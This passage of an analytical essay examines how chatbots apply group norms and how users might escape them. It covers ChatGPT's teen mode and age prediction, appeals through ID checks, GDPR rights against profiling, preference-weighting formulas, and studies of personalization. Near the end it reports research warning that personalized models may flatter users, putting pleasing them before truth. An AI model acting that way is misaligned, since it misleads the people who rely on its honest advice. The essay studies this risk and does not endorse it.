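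Since August, that version has been a named product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that it automatically includes people who state an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It reduces sensitive content, steers homework questions towards guided study, and restricts how the model presents itself. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of youth and families said the model shouldn't call itself a friend.

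The system mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. That rate would misclassify up to 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, though fewer if many of them had given their real age. The 12% figure is second-hand and dates from before the teen version's launch.

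A test by Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children, suggests that telling the chatbot one's age may not affect the assignment at all. Fowler (2026) recounts for the group, in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, that testers used accounts registered to adults and mentioned puberty, middle school and eventually, several times, that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* puts the number of prompts at 982, over one week. The prompts came from a limited set of accounts, so they weren't 982 independent trials, and a system that relies on usage over time might have switched the accounts later. Even so, the chatbot can evidently acknowledge a user's age while the system that assigns him keeps him in the adult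 version.

There is no published error rate for adults, only complaints. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adults who were placed in the teen version, but these cases don't show how common the mistake is. Nor does the 12% error rate for minors, because a developer can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. As with blocking a reply, the right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. If missing a minor did nine times as much harm as restricting an adult, the system should restrict anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor, even though nine in ten people right at that threshold would be adults.

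Even a low error rate among adults could affect many people, because adults are the larger group. Suppose there are $n$ adults for every minor, and the system misses a fraction $m$ of minors and restricts a fraction $f$ of adults. Adults then make up

$$\frac{nf}{nf + (1-m)}$$

of everyone it restricts. With seven adults per minor and $m$ at 12%, an error rate of 1% among adults would make them about 7% of that group. At 5%, they would be 28%.

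An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside verification company, by submitting a live selfie or a government ID. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. That is more than the yes or no that TechRadar described when the system launched. Some users TechRadar quoted objected to any selfie, and one threatened to delete his account.

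In January, OpenAI promised users placed in the wrong version that they would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. But according to the later help page, adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify at any time, while others have to check whether their account offers the option. Someone without a camera can use an ID, and someone without an ID may be able to use a selfie, depending on the country. A person who has neither, or who looks young and has no ID, may be unable to verify their age.

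OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once he has verified it. An adult who dislikes profiling can therefore end it by providing better evidence of his age than the profile contained. An easy appeal also makes a wrong restriction less harmful, because an adult mistaken for a minor can quickly undo it. This would justify restricting users on weaker evidence that they are minors, which could lead a company to ask more adults for images of their faces.

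### The teenager who belongs to the group

Verification fixes the assignment of an adult mistaken for a teenager, but it doesn't help a teenager who rejects the norm. Suppose a sixteen-year-old is writing a novel about the First World War and objects to the limits on graphic violence. If he sends Persona his passport, the passport will confirm that he is sixteen, and the limits will stay.

Every route between the two versions depends on the user's age, not on what he thinks of the rules. An adult can prove that he is over 18, and a teenager whom the system has moved into the adult version too soon can prove that he is younger. When a user turns 18, the protections switch off after a week's notice. A parent whose account is linked to a teenager's may be able to change some settings, but then the parent makes the decision.

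There is a good reason to stop teenagers from switching off some of the limits. OpenAI cites research on how teenagers differ from adults in impulse control and risk perception. If any teenager could switch off the limits on extreme dieting, those with eating disorders might be among the first to do so. But this reason hardly applies to a battle scene in a novel, and a thirteen-year-old isn't in the same position as someone two months short of eighteen. An appeal against the norm itself would need someone to consider the request, its purpose and the danger, which a document check doesn't do.

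The woman is in the same position as the novelist, since her passport would only confirm the assignment she wants to escape.

### Moving elsewhere

A user can override an assignment without the company's cooperation only by changing language, region or product. She could write in English, connect through a VPN in Sweden, or open another chatbot. To do this deliberately, she has to know that the answer is different there, but a chatbot that refuses in one language and then answers in another may have done so by chance.

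Changing her apparent location with a VPN also affects more than the norm she dislikes. If she appears to be in Stockholm, the chatbot may describe Swedish law and recommend a support group there. She would get her answer but lose the warning that police at home read people's messages. A chatbot that answered her question based on her real location would serve her much better. In some countries, using a VPN may itself attract attention.

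Some people can't leave their assigned group. The adult in evening classes has only her college's chatbot, and a person who speaks one language can't switch to another. When people do leave, the company may learn little from it. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguished customers who leave from customers who complain, and pointed out that complaint can weaken when leaving is easy. If the most determined dissenters all use VPNs, the group profile will seem to suit everyone who remains, and the logs may count dissenters who connect through Sweden as satisfied Swedish users.

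### Legal rights against profiling

European law gives a profiled user several rights, but they mostly govern the use of personal data rather than what a chatbot will discuss. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as interests, behaviour or location. Age prediction fits this definition. Looking up a user's country to guess what she finds offensive probably does too, but looking it up only to decide which law applies may not.

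Article 21 lets a person object to profiling on grounds relating to her particular situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests. The right applies when the company relies on its own legitimate interests or on a public task, but not when it relies on consent, a contract or a legal obligation, such as a national law requiring it to process her location. OpenAI provides an email address for objections to its use of data in age prediction, but protecting children is about as compelling a ground as a company could offer for refusing them.

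A successful objection might not change the answers a user gets. The company would have to stop profiling the user, but it could still apply its strictest norms to everyone whose age it doesn't know. OpenAI already defaults to its stricter teen version when it has incomplete information, so an adult who successfully objected could, in principle, end up with that version.

Article 22, which bears more directly on the norm itself, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, which are safeguards the young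 novelist lacks.

It is far from clear whether a chatbot's refusal is significant enough to fall under Article 22. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. One declined question seems much less serious. A lasting restriction on a service someone relies on for study or medical questions is more likely to qualify, as is a refusal to help someone find a shelter. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a company couldn't easily avoid Article 22 by arguing that its age model only produces an estimate and the chatbot then acts on it.

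Article 38 of the Digital Services Act resembles a right to refuse assignment more than either of these. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it requires them to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. A recommender system suggests or ranks information, so a chatbot's search results might qualify, but an answer it composes fits the definition less well. Even where the article applies, it removes the profile from the ranking but leaves the provider's content rules in place, including any norm that applies to everyone in a country.

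These rights also depend on location. The GDPR covers people in the EU who use a service offered there, along with processing by companies established there. The woman could use it during her week in Stockholm, when she already gets her answer, but probably not at home.

### A right to be an exception

Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan proposed a broader protection in *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), which concerns employers, judges and lenders who rely on statistical rules. Even an accurate rule has exceptions, and they argue that a decision-maker shouldn't presume that the rule suits a particular person. Before applying it, the decision-maker should take due care, in proportion to the possible harm, to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. This means considering how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is, and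 how much harm a mistake would do.

Under the proposal, the chatbot would have to consider whether the woman might differ from her neighbours before refusing her, so she wouldn't have to discover her assignment and argue against it. Her question is already a strong hint that she does differ, and even a profile that fitted 96% of her neighbours wouldn't establish that it fitted her. The chatbot would need hardly any care for a harmless adaptation, such as a metaphor about the local tide.

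The right also covers dissent, which age verification doesn't. A person can be an exception because of what she believes, even if every fact in her profile is correct. But the right can't do much against a law that binds everybody, because such a law isn't based on a prediction about her that she could show to be wrong. For the young novelist, the right would require a more careful decision, which might still go against him.

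### False claims, relatives and records

A user can lie to get an override. A thirteen-year-old can enter a false birth date, and someone who wants help with a poison can claim to be a toxicologist. The possibility of lying is a much weaker objection to the woman's request, because if a user who shares her country's norm falsely claims to reject it, one more adult reads about how people come to know that they are gay.

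The same weighing of harms determines how sure a system must be that a user's claim is true. If wrongly answering would do 99 times as much harm as wrongly refusing, the system needs to be 99% sure, and the user's word alone will rarely be enough. If wrongly answering would do almost no harm, the system can accept nearly any claim, or answer without one.

Relatives can also force an override on someone. OpenAI's rules for parental controls partly guard against this. When a user turns 18, the connection to her parent's account ends automatically, and OpenAI says a parent can restore it only if she accepts an invitation. But ChatGPT tells the parent that the accounts have been unlinked. A father who pays her rent can demand that she accept a new invitation, or he can take her phone and turn on the stricter setting himself, which is as easy for him as it is for her.

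Then there is the record. If the woman writes "I'm gay" to get past a norm, the sentence may stay in her chat history, where her brothers can find it. A setting can expose her without any words. Suppose 5% of users are gay, and 40% of them turn on a switch labelled "allow LGBTQ topics", compared with 2% of everyone else. Someone who sees the switch on her phone can then infer a probability of

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 51\%$$

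that she is gay, up from 5%. If the same switch also covered war reporting and sexual health, so that 30% of other users had a reason to turn it on, the probability would be under 7%. Broad labels protect dissenters by giving them company. It would help further if the override lasted for one conversation, required no reason and left nothing in the account.

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation deserves the same special protection as data that states it. The ruling limits what a company may do with a record in Europe, but it doesn't protect a user whose brother has her phone.

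### Making some overrides easier than others

ChatGPT makes it easier to add restrictions than to remove them. An adult who wants less sensitive content can change a setting, but an adult who wants to leave the teen version has to show their face or an ID, and a teenager who wants to leave it has to wait. This is sensible for someone like the Swede who wants no betting tips. But a gay fifteen-year-old who cuts himself off from information about homosexuality, perhaps because his parents are watching, may end up worse off.

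Grading requests by possible harm would work better than grading them by direction alone. An adult should be able to change the tone or cultural framing of an answer with a sentence. A sentence should also be enough to get lawful information that a local norm would withhold, without proof, because a false claim there does little damage. Requiring proof makes sense when a norm protects people the system can't otherwise recognise, as with age. If an answer could help someone kill other people, no statement about the user's culture or convictions should unlock it.

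It is harder to decide how easily a user should be able to refuse norms that protect her from herself. A delay, which ChatGPT's switch lacks, would help the woman with anorexia. Her request to loosen her own rule against calorie targets could take effect after three days, for example, or after she talks with someone she named in advance.

A delay is dangerous if somebody else chose the restriction. A controlling husband could set the strictest level, and his wife would have to wait three days to undo it. These locks should therefore expire unless the user renews them, and they should never hide a shelter's phone number or a notice that the chatbot has left something out. Even with these limits, he could restrict much of what she reads for a while. A developer has to weigh that against the relapses a lock might prevent, and there seems to be no data on how often either happens.

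## Learning an individual's norms instead of the group's

Each of these overrides requires the user to act. A system could also start from the group's norms and move towards the user's own as it learns how she responds. Starting from her own norms is hard because one person's interactions are often too few to learn from. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that developers therefore borrow information from groups of users with similar preferences.

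### From the group's average to the user's own

Statisticians have a standard formula for combining the two. Suppose a system has to estimate how freely a user wants a chatbot to discuss some subject, on a ten-point scale. Let $\bar{x}_u$ be the average of the $n$ observations it has of her, such as her ratings of earlier answers, and $\bar{x}_g$ the average for her assigned group. The estimate is

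$$\hat{x}_u = w\,\bar{x}_u + (1-w)\,\bar{x}_g, \qquad w = \frac{nt}{nt+s}.$$

Here $t$ is the variance within the group, or how much its members really differ, and $s$ is the variance of the noise in each observation. Ratings are noisy because people get tired, misread answers, or dislike the wording of an answer they otherwise wanted. As an estimate of the user's real preference, her own average has an error variance of $s/n$, and the group's average has an error variance of $t$. The formula weights each average in inverse proportion to its error variance. Actuaries use the same method to set premiums for customers with a short history of claims.

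Suppose a dissenting member's real preference is 6 in a group that averages 4, with $t = 1$ and $s = 4$. After one observation, $w$ is 0.2 and the estimate is about 4.4. After four, $w = 4/(4+4) = 0.5$ and the estimate is about 5, halfway between the group's average and her preference. $w$ always reaches 0.5 after $n = s/t$ observations.

A system that assumes too little variation within the group therefore keeps applying the group's norms to dissenters for too long. The table compares the weight the system gives to the user's own average when it assumes the correct variance and when it assumes a quarter of that variance.

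| Observations | Weight on the user, $t = 1$ | Weight on the user, $t = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 16 | 80% | 50% |
| 64 | 94% | 80% |

This mistake is easy to make because a developer who collects only two ratings per group, as SPICA guaranteed, will often see no disagreement within a group even when its members disagree a lot. If the system then assumes no variation, $w$ stays at zero however much the user tells it, and the system behaves like pure group-level routing.

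Even with the right variance, the formula suits typical members better than dissenters, because it minimizes the average squared error over the whole group. For a member whose preference lies a distance $d$ from the group's average, the expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2 d^2 + w^2\,\frac{s}{n}.$$

With four observations this comes to $0.25d^2 + 0.25$, while her own average alone would have an expected squared error of 1. Anyone more than about 1.7 points from the group's average would do better if the system used only their own average. That is about 8% of members if preferences follow a bell curve. It includes the dissenter in the example, whose expected squared error is 1.25.

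On a contested subject, preferences may not follow a bell curve at all, and a group may split into a large camp and a small one. Suppose 4% of a population reject a norm, and they are 50 times as likely as everyone else to ask where a gay person can find support. The probability that someone who asks this rejects the norm is then

$$\frac{0.04 \times 50}{0.04 \times 50 + 0.96} \approx 68\%.$$

A system that accounted for the split could revise its estimate sharply after one answer, whereas the averaging formula would move the estimate only a fifth of the way toward that answer.

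### Past ratings, written profiles and demographics

The formula does not specify what a system should record about a person. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared three options: her past ratings, a written description of her values, and her demographics. A language model writes the description by reading some of her ratings and suggesting values that might explain them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model is trained to predict her other ratings from that description.

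The researchers measured how much usable information a description $r$ contains by how far it reduces the second model's prediction error:

$$I(r) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, r).$$

$H(Y \mid X)$ is the model's average loss when it predicts a rating $Y$ from the item $X$ alone, and $H(Y \mid X, r)$ is its loss when it also has the description.

Past ratings generally carried the most information. On the four largest of six datasets, the written profiles kept over 70% of it. The model writes each profile from the ratings, so the profile can add almost nothing to them, but a person can read and correct a paragraph about her values more easily than a list of scores. Demographics mostly helped little, except on a survey of American political opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics did better than the profiles. So a group label may be most useful on the questions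 that divide that group from others.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into clusters by which of a few profiles best predicted their ratings. On all three large datasets with demographic data, these clusters explained ratings better than grouping by any single trait, without using more groups. In DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, two clusters, one broadly tolerant of offensive language and the other sensitive to it, kept 60% of the usable information and predicted ratings better than country did. A four-cluster division cut almost evenly across every demographic group. In the political survey, however, the clusters largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives.

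Clustering would still assign the woman who asked about being gay to a group, but it would use her own judgments to place her with people who judge answers as she does, wherever they live. Sorensen and colleagues see a moral advantage in this, because people can partly choose their values but not their country of birth. Eidelson's account of respect for individuals also supports this approach.

Only three of the four large datasets provide evidence about people, because the "raters" in the fourth are abstract values, rights and duties. Several values can explain the same ratings, and the model that writes the profile may pick one arbitrarily. The study also required at least four ratings from each person, which a new user hasn't given.

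### Steering answers by a person's measured values

A system that predicts someone's ratings well may still be unable to write an answer that suits her. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to change the answers themselves. They started with questionnaires measuring how much 959 Americans prioritized each of 19 values, including achievement, power and concern for others. They picked 152 of the resulting profiles, chosen to differ as much as possible, and had Llama-3.1-8B respond to invented requests for advice in which two values conflict.

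For each request, a classifier scores the relevance $r_v$ of every value $v$ as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies $r_v$ by $u_v$, the user's priority for that value relative to her own average, and selects the two values with the highest product. It then prompts the model to favour those two and to play down relevant values that she ranks low. Two stronger versions also alter the model's internal activations or add small trained components, called adapters, for the chosen values.

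GPT-4o-mini then rated which values each answer expressed. The table shows the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's priorities, along with GPT-4o's score for reasoning quality.

| Information or method | Match with the user's values | Reasoning, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Two relevant values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
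| Same prompt, altered activations | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Same prompt, adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation together made practically no difference. The two relevant values improved the match more than all 19 did, so selecting the right facts about a user seems to matter more than having many of them.

Human readers noticed a much smaller change. When 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed the targeted values, answers from the two-value prompt scored 0.19 points higher than ordinary answers on a six-point scale. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not run this test on the adapters, which had the best automatic score. The automatic score is also somewhat circular, because it rewards a model for expressing the values the prompt told it to express.

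The gains were also uneven. With adapters, the match ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on the user's top value, and was generally lowest for people who prioritize power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect these values conflict with the cautious, prosocial tendencies models acquire in training. If so, personalization works least well for people who dissent from the model's norms.

The study measured which values an answer expressed, not whether the user preferred it or whether the model refused. A chatbot that had learned how much the woman values independence might encourage her to change careers but still refuse to answer her question about being gay.

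### Asking instead of guessing

When a model knows nothing relevant about a user, it can say so or ask, but it often guesses silently instead. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on requests whose answers depend on where the user lives, such as one for reliable mobile carriers. The answers suited the user's country 99.70% of the time when the models knew the country, but only 9.79% of the time when they had no context. Without context, the models mostly assumed that the user lived in the United States or another Western country, and they neither mentioned the assumption nor asked. The 9.79% figure would therefore have been higher if the test had included more American users.

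A long memory doesn't solve the problem. Okite and colleagues built histories of up to 500 conversations in which a useful fact about the user came up while discussing something else. Search tools usually missed the fact because they retrieve conversations on the same subject as the new request. In the hardest cases, one standard tool placed a revealing conversation among its top five results 0.67% of the time. When GPT-5.4-mini received the user's side of 50 conversations, its accuracy across all kinds of request rose only from 47.4% to 51.4%. In the weighting formula, $n$ should therefore count only the observations a system finds and uses, which may be far fewer than it stores.

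LUCid's scoring can penalize answers that suit dissenters. For requests that depend on religion, the judging model checks whether an answer fits the likely norms of a person of that faith. A chatbot that had learned that a Muslim user eats pork and suggested bacon for his nachos would probably lose the point.

Asking is efficient because a direct reply contains little noise. Suppose $t = 1$, and $s$ is 4 for a rating but 0.25 for a direct reply. One reply then gives $w = 1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$, as much as 16 ratings. Too many questions would be tiresome, but Wu and colleagues' safety method needed fewer than three on average. A chatbot can also answer first and state its assumption, for example by saying that it listed American carriers and can list others.

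A chatbot should ask the woman what kind of answer she wants instead of asking about her personally. It could offer general information, a warning about local risks, or both. She could then get a suitable answer without having to write that she is gay or that she disagrees with her neighbours. But asking won't help if the company has already decided that the law forbids an answer.

### The costs of learning about each user

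A system that learns from individuals has to keep records of them. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warned that personalized models could invade privacy, profile people without their consent and encourage dependence. They also noted that inferring users' traits silently makes profiling more likely, while asking for ratings requires users to do unpaid work. People poorly served by the defaults may have to do most of that work. In the weighting example, a typical member gets a suitable answer from the first day, while the dissenter has to supply 16 observations to close 80% of the gap.

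A randomized trial at Google DeepMind casts doubt on some of these fears. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version used summaries of the earlier conversations, another used answers to a survey taken before the study, and a third had no personal information. Neither kind of personalization made people feel closer to the chatbot, accept its impossible suggestions more often, or report disclosing more.

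Their messages suggest otherwise. The number of personal details in them rose by about 0.25 a day with the version that remembered conversations and by 0.16 with the version that had no information. This result was exploratory and not corrected for the study's many comparisons, and five days is a short time. If it holds up, a chatbot with a memory would gradually collect more about people than they realize they are giving it. If the woman's brothers opened a file of her learned preferences, it could be as dangerous to her as her chat history. Such a file is also useful to anyone who wants to influence her, since people are likely to be more easily persuaded by messages that match their values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore want companies to obtain consent that users can withdraw, and to tell users when content reflects their values.

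Individual learning also works worst on rare but grave requests. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 1,000 questions a year, and one in 10,000 is about violence at home. On average, the system would need 40 years to collect the four observations that move its estimate halfway from the group's norm to hers. The first time she asks, $n$ is zero, so the answer depends entirely on the group's norm when a bad norm could do her the most harm.

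A system could try to infer what a person wants from her other conversations, but someone who tolerates swearing may not want blunt advice about an abusive husband. Models don't reliably apply even a known fact across subjects. When Okite and colleagues told models that a user was a teenager, at least 90% of each model's answers to requests about alcohol or explicit material were suitable, but for film recommendations the share ranged from 23% to 55%, depending on the model.

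A system may also learn preferences the user wants to be rid of. The Swede who asked for no betting tips may still open them when they appear. The weighting formula would treat his rule and his clicks as noisy measurements of a single preference and average them, so he would still get some tips. If the woman with anorexia asks for calorie targets every day of a relapse, her average will move steadily towards what the illness makes her want. Kirk and colleagues don't claim that a personalized model gives people what they would endorse on reflection, and they expect it to reinforce some users' biases. A system would do better to give a rule the user deliberately set priority over her later behaviour, though a husband could have set the rule for her.

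Adapting to a user can also turn into flattery. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that the mechanisms that make a model sensitive to culture can also make it put pleasing the user before telling the truth. The risk may depend on the model's role. In experiments with simulated users, *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personal information helped a model reframe problems when it acted as an adviser, but gave it reasons to agree when it acted as a peer. A chatbot that presents itself as a friend might therefore be a poor choice for someone who needs to hear that her diet is dangerous.

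### Shared standards and the bounds of personalization

Group norms at least give people a common standard. *More Than 1v1* (2026), on AI systems for families with young children, describes parents who wanted output to reflect their child's temperament and the family's routines. It warns that advice fitted too closely to a family's preferences could drift from professional standards. A family's dislike of hospitals, for instance, shouldn't change a chatbot's advice on when a feverish baby needs a doctor. The proposed remedy is to let experts limit how far the advice can vary, but it is still unclear how to do this across many cultures. Whoever chooses the experts would face the same disagreements as a developer who builds a group profile.

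Personalization could also weaken accountability. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) considers the objection that nobody could audit billions of systems that each behave differently. It proposes "bounded personalization", in which style and emphasis adapt to the user while commitments to accuracy, safety and ethical behaviour stay the same for everyone. It adds that systems already behave inconsistently. Auditors could also test a varied sample of profiles, much as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did with 152.

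The reply works for a preference about tone, but it doesn't settle the woman's case. Her government may consider a ban on discussing homosexuality a safety rule, while she considers the answer to her question basic information. Both could accept bounded personalization and still disagree about whether her question is within the bounds.

Giving every user private norms could also make refusals harder for dissenters to challenge. When a chatbot gives everyone in a country the same notice, people can compare answers, complain together or show the notice to a journalist. If it refused only some people, for reasons inferred from their behaviour, each might think she had phrased her question badly.

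Kirk and colleagues propose bounds in three tiers, in which a lower tier can't override a higher one. The law is the highest tier and rules out personalization towards content such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Companies then set their own limits, so one might allow a model with far-right or far-left views while another permits only centrist ones. Users can personalize whatever remains, such as the style or reading level of an answer.

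The scheme would stop a user from personalizing a model into helping with an atrocity, but it offers the woman little. If the top tier includes every national law, it includes a ban on "propaganda" that her preferences can't override. Kirk and colleagues also mention international rights frameworks, under which such a ban might fail, but they don't say which prevails when national law conflicts with those frameworks. Even without a ban, a cautious company could refuse her under the second tier. Like most of the companies' own hard rules, the tiers only set limits, so users would still need minimum protections, especially new users, whom the system hasn't yet observed.
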